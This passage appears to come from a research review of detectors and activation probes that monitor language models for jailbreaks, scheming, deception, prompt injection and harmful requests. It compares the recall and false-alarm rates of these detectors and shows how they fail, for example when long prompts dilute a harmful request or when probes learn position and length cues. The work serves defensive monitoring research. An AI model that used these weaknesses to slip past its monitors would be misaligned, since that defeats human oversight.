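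| Failure left out (Gemma 2 9B) | Original guard model | At least one of six guard models | One guard model trained on all six other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
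| Controlling responses | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

Training on all the other kinds of failure together clearly helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but hardly at all with insecure code. The improvement for scheming appeared in all six models tested, but for other failures it depended on the model. With Qwen2.5 32B, at least one of the six guard models caught 27.8% of the missing-tools cases, while the guard model trained on all the other kinds caught 7.3%.

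The comparison somewhat favours the six separate guard models, because each has its own 1% threshold and together they could flag up to 6% of normal conversations. Variety may therefore help a little more than the table suggests. Feng and colleagues are still right not to rely on it, because a developer could not have predicted from the normal data which failures it would help detect.

### The cost in harmless conversations

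At the same thresholds as before, the guard model alone flagged none of MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations, and the combination with perplexity flagged 10.9%. The combination with the Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of them but only 1.8% of the English conversations in which the assistant wrote insecure code, because it scored the harmless Swahili as far more unusual.

Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis distance. The share of Swahili conversations flagged fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and the published average recall stayed at 44.8%. This repair needs few examples, but 7.6% is still far above the 1% rate on normal conversations. Someone also has to notice each harmless new kind of conversation and confirm that it is safe.

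A calculation shows how so few examples can have such a large effect. Suppose a developer fits the distance to 40,000 conversations, and Swahili conversations lie 100 standard deviations from the centre in one direction. Adding 20 of them raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 1 + (20/40,000) × 100² = 6. Their distance then falls from 100 to 100/√6, or about 41. However far away the new examples originally lay, their distance in that direction cannot exceed about √(40,000/20) = 45 once the developer adds them.

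The larger variance also reduces the distance of harmful Swahili conversations that lie in the same direction. MOOD contains no such conversations, so the unchanged recall does not show whether the repaired detector would catch them. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the guard model raised no false alarms because it correctly classified the conversations as safe or because it failed to respond to Swahili.

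### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) get a more optimistic result in *Trust The Typical*. They train a detector, T3, only on safe English prompts and report that it works in more than 14 languages. T3 uses three existing language models to turn each prompt into sets of features. For each set, it calculates four measures of where the prompt lies relative to known safe prompts, such as whether it is near any of them. It then flags prompts with an unusual combination of these measures.

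One version of T3 had an AUROC between 0.977 and 0.982 in each of 14 languages on a collection of toxic prompts. This is compatible with the Swahili result because the two tests measured different things. Ganguly and colleagues tested harmful prompts in each language against safe prompts from a general collection of conversations, and did not separately test harmless prompts in each language. An AUROC of 0.98 for Japanese therefore does not show how often T3 would flag harmless Japanese prompts, since a detector that flagged everything in Japanese could score just as well.

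T3 might still have fewer false alarms on foreign languages than MOOD's detector. At least one of T3's three feature models was built for many languages, so a harmless question may have similar features in English and Japanese. MOOD's distance uses features from a guard model trained to separate safe from unsafe conversations on a narrow dataset. Testing T3 on harmless translated prompts would show how much this difference matters.

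T3's results may also depend on how common harmful prompts are. Two of its four measures compare a prompt's nearest neighbours in the test batch with known safe prompts, to see whether the safe prompts lie equally close. If a batch contains many similar harmful prompts, they are one another's neighbours and few safe prompts lie among them. A lone harmful prompt in ordinary traffic has only ordinary neighbours, so safe prompts will probably lie equally close and make it look more typical. When T3 caught 95% of harmful prompts, it flagged less than 2% of safe ones using all four measures, but about 20% to 35% without these two. An operator who checks prompts one at a time might get results closer to the higher rate.

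T3's performance also varied with the kind of harm. At 95% recall, it flagged only 2.0% of safe prompts in a test on offensive social-media posts, where the best competitor flagged 51.7%. In a test on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the better version of T3 flagged 58.5% of safe prompts. Offensive posts differ in wording from ordinary requests to an assistant, while a request for dangerous instructions can look much like any other request for instructions.

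T3 did no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5, when Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred responses in HH-RLHF as safe data and the rejected responses as harmful data. Every other method they tried did equally poorly. The paired responses were often nearly identical, and many of the preferred ones contained offensive language. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that the method works only when safe and harmful text occupy separate regions and the safe data are actually safe. Deception about a playlist doesn't meet the first condition, because almost the whole conversation is normal.

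### Activation probes for Gemini

MOOD's guard models and T3 run additional language models on each conversation. An activation probe needs much less computation because it uses features that the monitored model has already calculated. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes to find requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025. Their work informed the activation probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

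The simplest version gives each token a score and averages the scores:

S = (1/n) Σ w · x_j

Here x_j is the feature vector at token j, w is a list of learned weights, and n is the number of tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 100 tokens, each scoring 10 points above normal. The request raises the average score by 1 point in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.001 in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, which might contain several software projects. The same dilution affects perplexity in MOOD. The simple activation probe missed 99.1% of attacks in long prompts.

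An attention-based activation probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but its weights must add up to 1 across the whole prompt. It missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Another design, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token instead of an average, so adding harmless text cannot hide a harmful request. However, a longer prompt has more harmless tokens that could score highly. If each token independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause one about 1% of the time, and a harmless prompt of a million tokens almost always would.

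Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise for most of their later tests. Their activation probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as its score. A short harmful passage can still score high, but a single odd token has less effect.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted error |
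|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.53% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 5.35% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the length problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The ten-token design, trained only on short prompts, achieved nearly the same weighted error, a measure that covers nine test sets and gives false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks.

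The developers could make this repair because they knew that long prompts would arrive and could test for them. Changing the design does not remove the need for varied training data. Kramár and colleagues also trained on ordinary traffic, harmless security questions, and conversations that gradually reveal harmful intent. Their chosen activation probe still missed 26.3% of the multi-turn attacks. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) found that the amount of data needed also depends on what the probe is meant to detect. Cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 reduced AUROC by a few hundredths for harmful replies, but by up to 0.21 for failures to follow instructions.

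To use the larger model's judgement without running it on every prompt, Kramár and colleagues built a cascade in which Gemini 2.5 Flash judges only the prompts about which the activation probe is uncertain. Sending about 8% of prompts to the larger model gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although the uncertainty in this result was large. As in the two-stage check of a model's consistency, the second stage cannot correct a confident mistake by the first. None of these measures does much to stop attackers who adapt their requests to the detector.

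### Activation probes that respond to the situation

Several studies from 2026 found that activation probes had learned to recognise the circumstances in which a failure usually occurs rather than the failure itself. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied AI agents that read emails, files and web pages. A prompt injection is text in one of these sources that tells the agent to do something its user did not request. Researchers usually train probes to detect injections on attacked conversations, labelling the moments just after the agent reads an injection as positive and all other moments as negative.

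An injection usually appears at a predictable stage and lengthens the text. Kale and Vishwanath showed that a classifier using only seven numbers about position and length could score an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the usual test. They therefore built harder comparisons, including the same moment without the injection and a harmless notice in the same format, and then added these two kinds of harmless example to the training data. The table gives the median share flagged across six open models at the default threshold.

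| Text the agent has just read | Familiar applications, usual → new training | New applications, usual → new training |
|---|---|---|
| Injection without special formatting (should be flagged) | 98% → 96% | 95% → 58% |
| Same moment, no injection | 80% → 17% | 70% → 6% |
| Harmless notice formatted like an injection | 98% → 11% | 94% → 10% |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 90% → 33% | 82% → 15% |

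Training on the matched examples removed most false alarms, even in new applications. It also reduced false alarms on harmless instructions to human readers, although no such instructions appeared in training. In new applications, however, the activation probes missed far more unformatted injections at the default threshold. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal text in the training applications, they caught a median of 82% of successful attacks in new applications, about the same as the 80% for the usual training. The results varied between models, so the main benefit in new applications was fewer false alarms.

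A similar confusion can arise between a harmful request and a harmful response. In *Latent Safety Probes*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, refuses a user's request for a graphic description of domestic violence. An activation probe trained to recognise harmful requests scored the case 0.998, while one trained to predict harmful responses scored it 0.069. Both scores were correct for what each probe was trained to detect, but an operator who used the first probe to find misbehaviour would count a proper refusal as a failure.

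Li, Yang and colleagues also show that the features can contain the information an operator needs. Activation probes trained on labelled responses predicted harmful responses to new requests with an AUROC of 0.983 for Llama and between 0.889 and 0.938 for three other models. When the test included only harmful requests, the AUROC for Llama was still 0.973. The probes relied on labels for the behaviour itself, and the test requests came from the same kind of scenario as the training requests.

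Activation probes often perform worse on harder comparisons and new datasets. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites a test in which AUROC fell to between 0.59 and 0.69 when the harmful and harmless texts covered the same topics. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), probes trained on one set of deceptive responses had AUROCs of 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606 on three others. Probes trained on each of those three datasets, using a reduced set of 100 feature directions, reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The features still contained evidence of deception, but the original probes had learned to combine features in a way that did not carry over to the other datasets.

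Choosing an activation probe for a known type of deception can help. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the best single probe improved AUROC by only 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception afterwards improved it by 0.108. As with the ImageNet features discussed earlier, most of the gain required knowing what kind of novelty to expect.

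Even an activation probe that ranks cases well may not give useful alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested whether activation probes could predict when an agent would carry out an injected instruction. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of the 38 test cases with unsafe behaviour when its threshold allowed 5% false alarms. Two other detectors had thresholds intended to give 10% false alarms but produced 18.7% and 20.0% on the test data. In two simpler tests, detectors that combined features with the visible text caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting.

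The false-alarm rate also depends on how an operator counts alarms. Gao treated ten attempts at the same task as one case. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 40% of harmless cases would produce at least one. This grouping also means that a thousand attempts at 100 tasks provide only 100 independent cases for calibration. In another test, Gao had only 23 harmless cases, too few to establish with 95% confidence that any threshold would keep false alarms below 10%. The detector therefore ran without a threshold and raised no alarms.
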